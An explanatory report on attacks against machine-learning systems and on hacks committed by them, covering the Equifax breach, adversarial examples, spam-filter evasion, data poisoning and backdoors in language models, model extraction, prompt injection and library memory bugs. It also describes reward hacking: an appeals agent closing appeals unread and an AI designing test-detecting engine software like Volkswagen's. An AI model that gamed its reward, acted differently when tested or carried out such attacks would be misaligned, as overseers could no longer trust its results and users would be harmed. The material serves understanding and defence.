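# Machine-learning systems as targets and producers of hacks

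## What a hack is, and how a learned system can suffer or commit one

Machine learning is a way of building software in which people supply examples or a score and a training procedure works out the behaviour. Spam filters, recommendation feeds and chatbots all use it. Like any software, these systems have flaws that attackers can exploit, some in ordinary code and some in what the system has learned. Learned systems can also find flaws elsewhere. A program trained to win a game may win by exploiting a mistake in the game, and a language model with the right tools can break into a computer network. Most of the vocabulary for both cases comes from computer security, predates the present wave of AI, and can be explained using a breach that involved no AI.

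### The Equifax breach

In 2017 attackers stole the personal information of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. The security technologist Bruce Schneier identifies the attackers as the Chinese military in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center. They got in through a website for consumer complaints, moved to other parts of the network, found usernames and passwords that gave them access to still more of it, and downloaded data for four months.

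The website ran on Apache Struts, a free package of ready-made code for web applications. Struts had a bug, which is a mistake in the specification or programming of software. Modern applications contain hundreds or thousands of bugs, and users seldom notice them. This one was in the handling of uploaded files. When a browser sends a file, it also sends a short label for the type of content. According to *S2-045*, the Struts developers' notice about the flaw, an invalid label triggered an error message, and a malicious one could make the server run the sender's commands.

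That made the bug a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can deliberately trigger to gain an advantage. A misspelled menu is a bug but not a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Knowing that the labels were badly handled was not enough to get into Equifax, because someone still had to write a label that triggered the flaw.

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The Apache Software Foundation, the volunteer body behind Struts, released one on 7 March 2017, the day it announced the flaw. The US Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax on 8 March, and the next day the company's security team emailed staff telling them to install the patch, according to the Belfer Center's *Equifax Data Breach*. But the complaints website stayed unpatched. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee later judged the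 breach "entirely preventable", according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

On 13 September 2017, Equifax confirmed that the attackers had used the March flaw. An earlier press report had blamed another Struts flaw, nine years old, which the developers had announced only on 4 September. Equifax had detected the intrusion in July. If the attackers had used the second flaw, the developers wrote in a statement (Apache Struts, 2017), they would have been using a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it. *Zero Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives much the same definition but also includes hardware.

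The difference matters for who could have prevented the theft. Nobody can install a patch for a zero-day, but a network built in layers can keep a break-in at the public website from opening the records behind it, and the Struts developers recommended building one. For known flaws, they advised installing security updates within hours or a few days, and observed that most of the breaches they hear about come through components known to be vulnerable for months or even years. Releasing a patch also puts organisations that have not yet installed it at greater risk, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs.

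### Hacks of other systems of rules

Schneier treats the Equifax break-in as one example of a hack, which he defines broadly as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. More briefly, he calls a hack something the system allows but its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Hacking differs from cheating. "It's following the rules, but subverting their intent," he writes. The Struts code followed its instructions when it received a strange label, and the people whose records Equifax held were harmed.

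The definition doesn't require a computer, and Schneier's main example is tax. A tax code takes in a year's financial information and produces an amount owed, by steps that should be deterministic. Tax codes have bugs. For example, a typing error in the US Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. No taxpayer could use the error to pay less, so it was a bug and not a vulnerability.

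The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" tax scheme rested on a vulnerability in how the laws of several countries interacted. A technology company assigned its intellectual property to subsidiaries abroad, and a combination of Irish and Dutch companies then moved the profits to places with little or no tax. No legislature had planned this result, the companies gained by it, and everyone else bore the cost. Tax lawyers use "loophole" for what programmers call a vulnerability, and "tax avoidance" for exploiting it.

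Patches exist here too, but they are usually slow. When the 2017 law capped the deduction for property taxes from the following year, some people tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 bill early. The US tax authority acted unusually quickly and ruled out most of these payments before 2017 ended. More often a fix needs new legislation, and it may be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should make it.

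Schneier concedes that his definition is subjective. What counts as a hack depends largely on whose intentions matter and where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a lobbyist gets a favourable clause written into a tax bill. The clause works as its drafter intended, so it is hard to call its use a hack of the tax code. Schneier says the lobbyist has hacked the process that makes tax law. The same questions about intentions and boundaries arise whenever a learned system does something its makers did not want.

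### Learning from examples and from rewards

People write every instruction in a conventional program, but some tasks can't be programmed this way. For example, a website may want to keep out photos of weapons. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a gun looks like from every angle and in every light, so engineers train a model instead, roughly as follows.

1. People label a large collection of photos, each as "weapon" or "no weapon".
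2. The engineers set up a model containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. The model combines the pixel values of a photo with these weights, layer after layer, and produces a score between 0 and 1. A high score stands for "weapon".
3. A formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label. For a photo labelled "weapon" a common choice is the negative logarithm of the score. A score of 0.9 then costs about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3.
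4. For every weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way: new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.
5. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the model on photos that were not in the training set, and if the results are good enough they put it to work.

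Training produces a file of numbers. The file contains no written rule that a barrel and a trigger make a gun, and an engineer who opens it will not find the reason for any particular decision. Schneier calls this the explainability problem, and mentions an image classifier that took a turtle for a rifle for reasons nobody could state precisely. The vocabulary of the Equifax case also fits poorly here, because a model may get a photo wrong even when the training code is free of mistakes, and then there is no faulty line to patch. The engineers can add examples and train again, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will classify the next turtle correctly.

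Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward, so nobody demonstrates the right move. The program takes an action, the environment changes, and a formula returns a number. Training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. In 2015 researchers trained such a program to play Breakout, a 1970s game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, using its score as the reward. It learned to tunnel through one column of bricks so that the ball bounced around behind the wall. Schneier counts this among the forerunners of AI hacking, but it fits his definition poorly because a high score was the point of the game and nobody lost anything.

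In a 2018 case, a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for not setting off its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the people who designed the scoring did not intend. The programmer wanted to prevent collisions, but the reward depended only on the sensor readings.

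Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn from examples. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the "label" is whatever comes next, so people do not have to label anything by hand. Developers then refine the model for particular uses with further examples and with rewards, a stage called post-training. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international review of the science.

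A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers write a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. The tools let the agent do more than write text, and the loop lets it try something else when an attempt fails. Agents can therefore link the stages of a cyberattack without a person in between. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) expected this to "change everything".

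### A photo-moderation service and its weak points

A hypothetical website where people post photos helps distinguish the kinds of attack. A trained model scores each photo, and the site blocks those that seem to show weapons. Users can appeal in writing to an agent, which can restore the photo. The image model and the language model inside the agent are the learned part of this service because their behaviour comes from training, and everything else is surrounding software.

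| Component | What it does | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos and labels | Supply the examples for the image model | Data poisoning: planting examples so that the resulting model misbehaves |
| Image model (learned part) | Scores each photo | Adversarial example: altering a photo, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong |
| Upload page | Receives files from strangers | A flaw like the one at Equifax, which lets the sender run commands on the server |
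| Image decoder | Turns a compressed file into pixels | A malformed file that triggers a bug in the decoder |
| Model loader | Reads the weights from a file, perhaps one downloaded from elsewhere | A file that carries a program along with the numbers |
| Servers, data stores and network | Hold photos, weights and decisions | Theft of the weights or of private photos; changing a decision after the model has made it |
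| Appeals agent (a learned part with tools) | Reads appeals and restores photos | Prompt injection: text in the appeal that the language model follows as an instruction |

Someone who wants to post a forbidden photo can try almost any row of this table, but the rows call for different defences. A faulty decoder needs a patch however accurate the image model is, and that patch won't stop a photo made to fool the model. The file upload at the top of the surrounding software is the same function that failed in Struts, and a photo service cannot do without it.

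An attacker may also want the opposite mistake. If a classifier can mistake a turtle for a rifle, a malicious user can try to get someone else's harmless pictures blocked. Such errors matter much more in a car than on a website. In Schneier's other example, a system read a stop sign with a few carefully designed stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45".

### Hacking on instruction and without it

So far the service has been the victim of a hack, but it could also commit one. Schneier distinguishes two cases. A person might instruct an AI to hack something, for example by giving it the world's tax codes and asking for profitable loopholes. Or an AI might hack a system inadvertently while pursuing another goal. This report calls the first case instructed exploitation and the second uninstructed exploitation.

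Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested the instructed kind of hack on computer networks. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised a publicly known vulnerability and wrote an exploit for it without looking anything up. In an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, Anthropic compares this to the Equifax breach, which also involved a publicly known flaw that had not been patched.

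A learned system can also commit a hack without being attacked or told to cheat its users. Suppose the owners of the photo service train the appeals agent with a reward for every appeal it closes. Reading appeals takes time, so an agent that closes them unread will score very well, and the owners will be pleased with the weekly figures.

Schneier thinks both kinds are dangerous, "but the second is more dangerous because we might never know it ...". His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed its cars to detect an official emissions test and switch on the full emissions controls only while the test lasted. On the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception lasted more than ten years and was exposed in 2015 because scientists at West Virginia University had measured the exhaust of cars on the road. An AI asked to design engine software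 that gives the best performance and passes the test could arrive at the same design. In a talk reported in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), Schneier pictured the company celebrating its new design without realising that it was a fraud.

The Volkswagen case complicates this argument, because the engineers knew what they were doing and the public still found out only by luck. Instructed hacks can also stay hidden for a long time. But at Volkswagen, investigators could question the people who knew, and any of them could have talked. If an uninstructed hack comes out of training, there may be nobody to ask, and the weights are no easier to read than those of the photo model.

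The known cases probably give a misleading picture as well. Schneier mentions a driverless-car program that met its goal of keeping up a high speed by spinning in circles, which its programmers easily noticed. Subtler hacks are less likely to be noticed and therefore less likely to be listed as examples, so such lists are little help in judging how common subtle hacks are.

Schneier argued in 2021 that an AI would cheat because it does not understand the concept of cheating. That step in his argument is now dated, since current language models can explain what Volkswagen did and why it was fraud. However, a system may be able to describe a rule and still break it when its training has rewarded the result.

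### Three conditions

According to Schneier, an AI can start looking for a hack in a system of rules only when three conditions hold. The rules must be in a form that a computer can process. The AI must have a stated goal, which engineers call an objective function. It also needs feedback on how well it is doing, so that it can improve. The board game Go meets all three conditions easily because its rules are exact, the goal is to win, and the result of the game is the feedback. Simulated worlds meet them too, and Schneier gives this as the reason why most of the examples he could find in 2021 came from simulations. He puts ice hockey at the other extreme. A player once discovered that a curved stick gives faster shots, but an AI would have needed to model the stick, the puck and the players' bodies to find that out.

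The photo service meets the conditions in two ways. Its own agent has an objective, which is to increase the number of closed appeals, and gets feedback each time that number rises. An outsider who trains a program to disguise forbidden photos also has what is needed, because the site returns "accepted" or "blocked" for every upload. The service cannot easily withhold that result from an attacker, since honest users need it.

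Language models have loosened the first condition since Schneier wrote. He expected ambiguous law to be hard to translate into code, but a language model can take in a statute as ordinary text, ambiguities included. Feedback on legal hacks is harder to get. An agent that tries an exploit against a server often learns within seconds whether it worked and can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, while someone who tries a new reading of a tax treaty may wait years for an audit or a court ruling.

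## Attacks on what a system has learned, from spam filters onward

Spam filters were among the first learned systems that people had a financial reason to fool. A common type in the early 2000s, the naive Bayes filter, gave each word a score equal to the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A word twenty times as common in spam scored about +3, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail scored about −2.3. The filter added up the scores of all the words in a message and blocked the message if the total was too high.

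A spammer can lower a message's spam score by leaving out bad words or adding good ones. The programmer Paul Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, saw no other way past such a filter. He wrote that spammers were trying both, but his filtering rate was still over 99.7%. Good words are hard to guess because they depend on the mail a person normally receives, and a word picked from a dictionary is probably not among them.

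In early 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who had written a spam filter himself, described a way to automatically find words that help spam get past a filter. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each with some random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which words helped. The second filter was a learned system attacking another, and the only feedback it needed was which messages had arrived. His mailing-list post *spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) explains that these filters accept a good word wherever it appears in a message. He had also tried an easier method, collecting uncommon words that appeared near his email address online, and about 40% of them counted as purely legitimate.

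Adding words to spam fooled some filters but not others. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu took one short spam message and added between 10 and 400 random words, making a thousand versions for each number of added words. One filter, CRM114, caught them all. Another, SpamBayes, passed 943 of 1,000 messages as legitimate when the message had 100 extra words from a list of common English words, but none when the 100 words came from a dictionary. After training on the original spam message, SpamBayes still passed 735 of the 1,000 messages with common words. Wittel and Wu thought Graham-Cumming's method too laborious to use against a single victim but possibly useful against a large group sharing one filter.

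*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest between spammer and filter designer as a game. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, if only because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the message's score under the filter's threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The designer can calculate these changes in advance and build a filter that accounts for them. In experiments on spam, such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. However, the calculation assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues conceded was unlikely in practice.

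*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the start of research on such attacks to 2004, with work on spam filters. Many people date it from the work on image recognition that became well known around 2014, but the paper calls this a misconception. The mathematics of the two cases is very similar.

### How small changes add up

A naive Bayes filter computes a linear score, in which each feature of the input makes its own contribution regardless of the others. A very simple image classifier does the same with pixels. Suppose a picture has n pixels with brightness values x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, and the model has one weight for each pixel. The score is

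w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the photo service described earlier might block any picture that scores above zero. An attacker wants it to block somebody else's harmless picture, but may change each pixel by no more than a small amount ε. Where the weight is positive, the attacker brightens the pixel by ε. Where the weight is negative, the attacker darkens it by ε. Either way that pixel adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and no permitted change could add more. The whole picture therefore shifts the score by

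ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight has a size of 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, so each pixel changes by two or three steps, which is hard to see. A common formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a score s into a probability. If the picture's score was −5, the change raises it to 5, and the model's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a weapon rises from 0.7% to 99.3%.

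Random noise of the same size changes the score much less. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, each pixel moves the score up or down by 0.001, and most of these movements cancel out. The typical size of the sum is the square root of the number of pixels times one movement, or 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The deliberate change moves the score a hundred times as far. With four times as many pixels, the ratio would be two hundred, so large inputs are especially vulnerable.

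Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Altering the images raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is a lot, but the digits were almost pure black and white and people could still read them.

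### From linear scores to neural networks

In a neural network the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there is no single weight to look up. But someone who has the network's weights can calculate what each pixel does near a particular picture. The calculation that gives training the slope of the loss for each weight also works the other way round, with the weights fixed and the pixels free to vary. It gives a slope for every pixel, and the attacker follows the slopes uphill:

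altered pixel = original pixel + ε × sign of the slope.

This is the best attack on a linear score, but only an approximation of the best attack on a neural network. The attacker can improve the approximation by taking many small steps and recalculating the slopes after each one.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), used slopes in this way against programs that detect malicious PDF files. The programs counted about a hundred keywords in each file's structure. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, because removing one could break the file. When the detectors were set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much more resistant at first, because the slope was close to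 zero for most malicious files and the attack had no direction to follow. The attack began to work on the networks too when the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards the harmless examples.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and found one for every picture they tried. They altered a set of photos so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified all of them as ostriches, though they looked almost the same as the originals. Random noise was less effective. A network correctly classified half of a set of digits that noise had made almost illegible to people, but none of the adversarial digits, which people could easily read.

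Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that a single step along the slopes was often enough to cause an error. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The researchers attributed this to how engineers build networks. Training works best when slopes stay steady over long distances, so engineers choose components that behave almost linearly, and many small changes to an input can then add up much as they do in a linear score.

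The same explanation covers why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network and gave them to a smaller network, which got 20% of them wrong. Larger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task end up with similar slopes. Any large enough change in roughly the right direction will work. When a neural network and a simple linear model both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

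Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, whereas the 2014 argument depended on the network being linear in that region. Three researchers at Berkeley also fooled boosted trees, a highly nonlinear type of model, according to *Learning Securely* in Communications of the ACM. The 2014 derivation shows that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that a model without it would be safe. A model's error can still rise along a path that crosses many linear pieces.

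### A turtle and a stop sign

If someone prints an altered image and photographs it from another angle, the camera, the light and the new viewpoint can destroy the alteration's effect. For a few years this suggested that physical objects might be fairly safe from such attacks.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle, a label they picked at random from the classifier's list. They had full access to the classifier and searched for a colour pattern that would fool it on average over many simulated views. Each step of the search used new combinations of angle, distance and lighting, and allowed for camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. In 100 photos of the printed turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled an unaltered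 printed turtle correctly every time. A baseball with a pattern meant to make the classifier see espresso was less successful, with 59 photos classified as espresso and 10 as a baseball. Covering more viewing conditions requires a larger change to the object, so these patterns are easier to see than the changes in an image file.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made image classifiers misread stop signs by adding a few black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti. They calculated the sticker pattern from real photographs of signs and simulated variations. Their first classifier distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign and got 91% right in ordinary tests. In a stationary test from 15 positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet, it always read the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45". When they filmed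 the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, the classifier gave that answer in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, read another stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the positions in the stationary test and in 87.5% of the sampled frames in the driving test.

These experiments tested image classifiers rather than a working car. Eykholt and colleagues had trained both classifiers, knew all the weights, and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the share of pictures classified as the chosen wrong sign fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it, and other researchers had reported that the detectors that do this resisted such attacks. Eykholt's group later fooled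 one of those detectors with an improved method. In a more realistic test, the security company McAfee put a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign, and a driver-assistance camera that Tesla had used misread the limit by 50 miles an hour. Removing a stop sign is a simpler way for a vandal to make drivers or cars miss it.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning changes the model itself by planting examples for it to learn from, whereas the attacks described so far change only the input. Spam filters were an early target of this too, because they learn from mail that strangers send. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, told SpamBayes developers about an experiment in which attackers sent spam containing huge lists of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Attackers who controlled 1% of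 the training messages could make the filter useless. A more focused version of the attack kept a victim from receiving particular emails.

Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Suppose an attacker slips photos of guns into the photo service's training set, each with a small yellow star in one corner and the label "no weapon". The model may learn that the star makes a photo acceptable. Ordinary tests will not reveal the problem because none of the test photos has a star.

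Language models are an obvious target because much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which made large models seem safer because they train on more text. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest learned from about 260 billion tokens (word fragments).

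Each poisoned document began with a piece of normal text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They planted 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random places in the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the training text of a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the tokens. If the attack required 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

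Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Each time, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. However, the gibberish attack is mild, and a model of 13 billion weights is small by current standards. They also didn't establish whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. In one experiment, the German backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

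Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In the simplest, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and were all labelled "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they tested it on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, it called 9.8% of them 7s. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. The classifier almost never labelled pictures without the patch as 7s.

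They propose that if the classifier saw only the poisoned pictures, where the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always occur together, it could account for the label "7" by the shape of the digit and mostly ignore the patch. The clean pictures show the same digits with their proper labels, so only the patch can explain the wrong ones. This may also help explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents works for language models of very different sizes. Extra clean text never contains the trigger, so it does not contradict what the models learn from the poisoned documents.

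A similar experiment with language models showed an attack that is harder to defend against. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They collected 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no specified user. This copy used German in its answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

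A person checking those 5,000 lists would have found only numbers, and a test model trained on them would have seemed normal. The effect has limits. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data, general instruction data did not produce a backdoor by itself, and the models were small. But the effect undermines the practice of testing a batch of data separately before mixing it with the rest.

### Copying a model and recovering its training data

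In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and recording its answers. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. The model returns the constant for an entirely black picture, and the constant plus one pixel's weight for a picture where only that pixel is bright. An attacker can therefore recover all the numbers in a 10,000-pixel model with 10,001 queries. Each query reveals less if the service returns only "accepted" or "blocked", but the attacker can still blend an accepted picture with a blocked one in different proportions to find the point where the answer changes, and repeat this in many directions.

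Large neural networks have far too many weights for this approach, but an attacker who only wants adversarial examples can manage with a rough copy, so hiding the weights is not enough to prevent this kind of attack. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on just 100 files labelled by the target. Attacks designed on the substitute worked on the target almost as often as attacks designed with full knowledge of it. Communications of the ACM reported that in 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tried this on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, knowing nothing about the models inside. After 800 queries to each, they could make examples that fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

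Attackers can also try to recover the data a model was trained on. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so an unusually confident answer suggests that a given medical record or photo was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker starts with a blank or random picture and uses the model's gradients to adjust it towards a high score for one label. If the label is a person's name in a face-recognition system, the result can resemble that person.

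Language models may repeat text from their training data. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and used statistical signs of memorisation to select 1,800 of them. Of these, 604 contained passages copied from the training data, including some people's names and contact details. The team needed only the ability to generate text and see the probability the model assigned to each passage, not access to the model's weights.

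### Why nobody can patch these flaws

Unlike the Struts flaw, these weaknesses don't come from a faulty line of code. The digit classifier's training program worked as intended, and the resulting weights work well on ordinary pictures. The weakness is spread across all of those weights.

Engineers can train systems differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several approaches on handwritten digits, using single-step attacks that changed brightness by up to a quarter of its range.

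| Defence | Adversarial digits misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Training on digits with random noise | 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise |
| Combining twelve separately trained networks | 91.1% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

The derivation explains why training on noise achieved so little: random changes hardly ever line up with the slopes, so noise almost never produces the kind of input an attacker would make. Adversarial training uses the attack itself to create new adversarial examples against the current network at each step, and adds them with their correct labels. This helped a great deal, but when the network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The figure of 17.9% applies only to the single-step attack used in training, and an attacker can take more steps.

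Many later defences failed because they made the attack harder to calculate without removing the adversarial examples. In defensive distillation, engineers train one network and then train a second on the probabilities that the first one produces. Early tests suggested that fooling the second network took eight times as much distortion. Carlini and David Wagner defeated this defence later in 2016. Distillation had flattened the slopes that the usual attacks follow, but a small change in the right direction could still fool the network. Biggio and colleagues had seen the same false sign of safety in their PDF detectors in 2013. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on missing or misleading slopes, and they defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part.

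Because of such results, researchers now normally test a defence with an attack designed specifically for it. Adversarial training has held up best. In 2024 a team led by Brian Bartoldson used it to reach about 74% accuracy on a standard set of small colour pictures when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 256 steps. An ordinary network gets nearly all of the unaltered pictures right and almost none of the attacked ones. The improvement took very large amounts of computation. Other researchers prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer to a given picture. The proofs are sound, but they don't cover larger changes such as stickers on a sign.

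Recent theory offers little hope of a simple fix. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that small changes to an input can fool most convolutional networks, the family that includes the classifiers fooled by the turtle and the stop sign. Its introduction, written more than twelve years after Szegedy and colleagues described the phenomenon, mentions "some attempts to explain" it.

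Backdoors are a further problem because engineers do not know which trigger to look for. They can retrain from scratch if they discover the poisoned examples, but they would have had no reason to suspect the lists of numbers in the German experiment. Language models that read outside text are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which retraining has not eliminated either.

For now, much of the protection has to come from outside the model. Goodfellow told Communications of the ACM that designers of self-driving cars should expect one adversarial example to make a whole subsystem fail, and should use several safety systems that an attacker can't defeat together. A car can compare the signs its camera detects with a map of known stop signs. The photo service can limit how many pictures one account submits and have a person check doubtful cases, although this costs money and also slows honest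 users.

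## Ordinary software flaws in machine-learning systems

Most of a machine-learning system is ordinary software, and so are the safeguards that engineers put around the model, such as a map of known stop signs or a limit on uploads. In his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier argued that most attacks will therefore target the software rather than the learned part. Every machine-learning system, he wrote, is a hybrid of the two. The training data is stored in the memory of a computer on a network connected to the internet.

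His example was the turtle that researchers had designed so that a classifier would identify it as a gun. He suggested that somebody could break into the system and swap the labels "gun" and "turtle" instead of working out a special colour pattern. An image model produces a score for each category, and people supply the category names. After the swap, the scores are as accurate as before, but the system reports guns as turtles. Better resistance to adversarial examples would not help, because the swap does not change the model.

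Schneier had seen the same pattern in cryptography. Researchers have spent decades looking for mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, and the ciphers have improved. But except in special cases, attackers get at secret messages through the computers, networks and people that use the cipher, which are much less secure. Academics call a cipher broken when they know an attack faster than trying every key, but even a broken cipher can be good enough in practice, because breaking into the computer is still easier. Schneier expected the same of models. For example, he thought stealing a model's file from a server would be easier than copying the model through queries.

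Schneier also expected the learned part to become harder to attack as the science matured, as ciphers had since the 1990s. So far this has hardly happened. Attackers generally have to go around a good modern cipher, but image classifiers still make many mistakes even with adversarial training, the best defence so far. Schneier conceded that machine learning lacked the sound mathematics of cryptography, and called it "hack after hack, kludge after kludge". His argument therefore depends on the surrounding software being even weaker than the learned part.

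### Memory errors in training libraries

Engineers rarely write all the code for training a model. They use a framework, which supplies ready-made parts of a neural network, and the framework relies on other packages to open images and sound files or to multiply tables of numbers. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined three popular frameworks. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and used 97 other packages, while Caffe had 127,000 lines and used 137. The researchers found dozens of flaws, fifteen of which received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. All fifteen were in packages the frameworks relied on, eleven of them in OpenCV, a library for handling images.

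One was a buffer overflow, a common memory error in which a program writes more data than fits in the fixed amount of memory it has set aside, overwriting whatever lies next to it. Some image files contain a table of colours and a number giving the table's length. OpenCV reserved room for 256 colours but did not check the number, so a malformed file could write data chosen by the sender into neighbouring memory. Xiao and colleagues gained remote control of a computer by giving such a file to an example image classifier supplied with Caffe. A photo service with this flaw would be open to the same kind of break-in that Equifax suffered.

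Other memory errors can change a model's answer. If a bug lets an attacker overwrite the memory that holds the program's result, the attacker can change "weapon" to "no weapon" without an adversarial example. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) used fuzzing to search for bugs that cause wrong answers. A fuzzing tool runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and records those that crash it. Because a wrong answer does not crash a program, the researchers added code that deliberately crashed it whenever it failed to find a face. The tool then altered a picture of a face so that OpenCV no longer recognised it, although it was still clearly a face. The cause was a bug in how the library drew the image. The study found seven bugs in OpenCV and three other programs, six of them exploitable.

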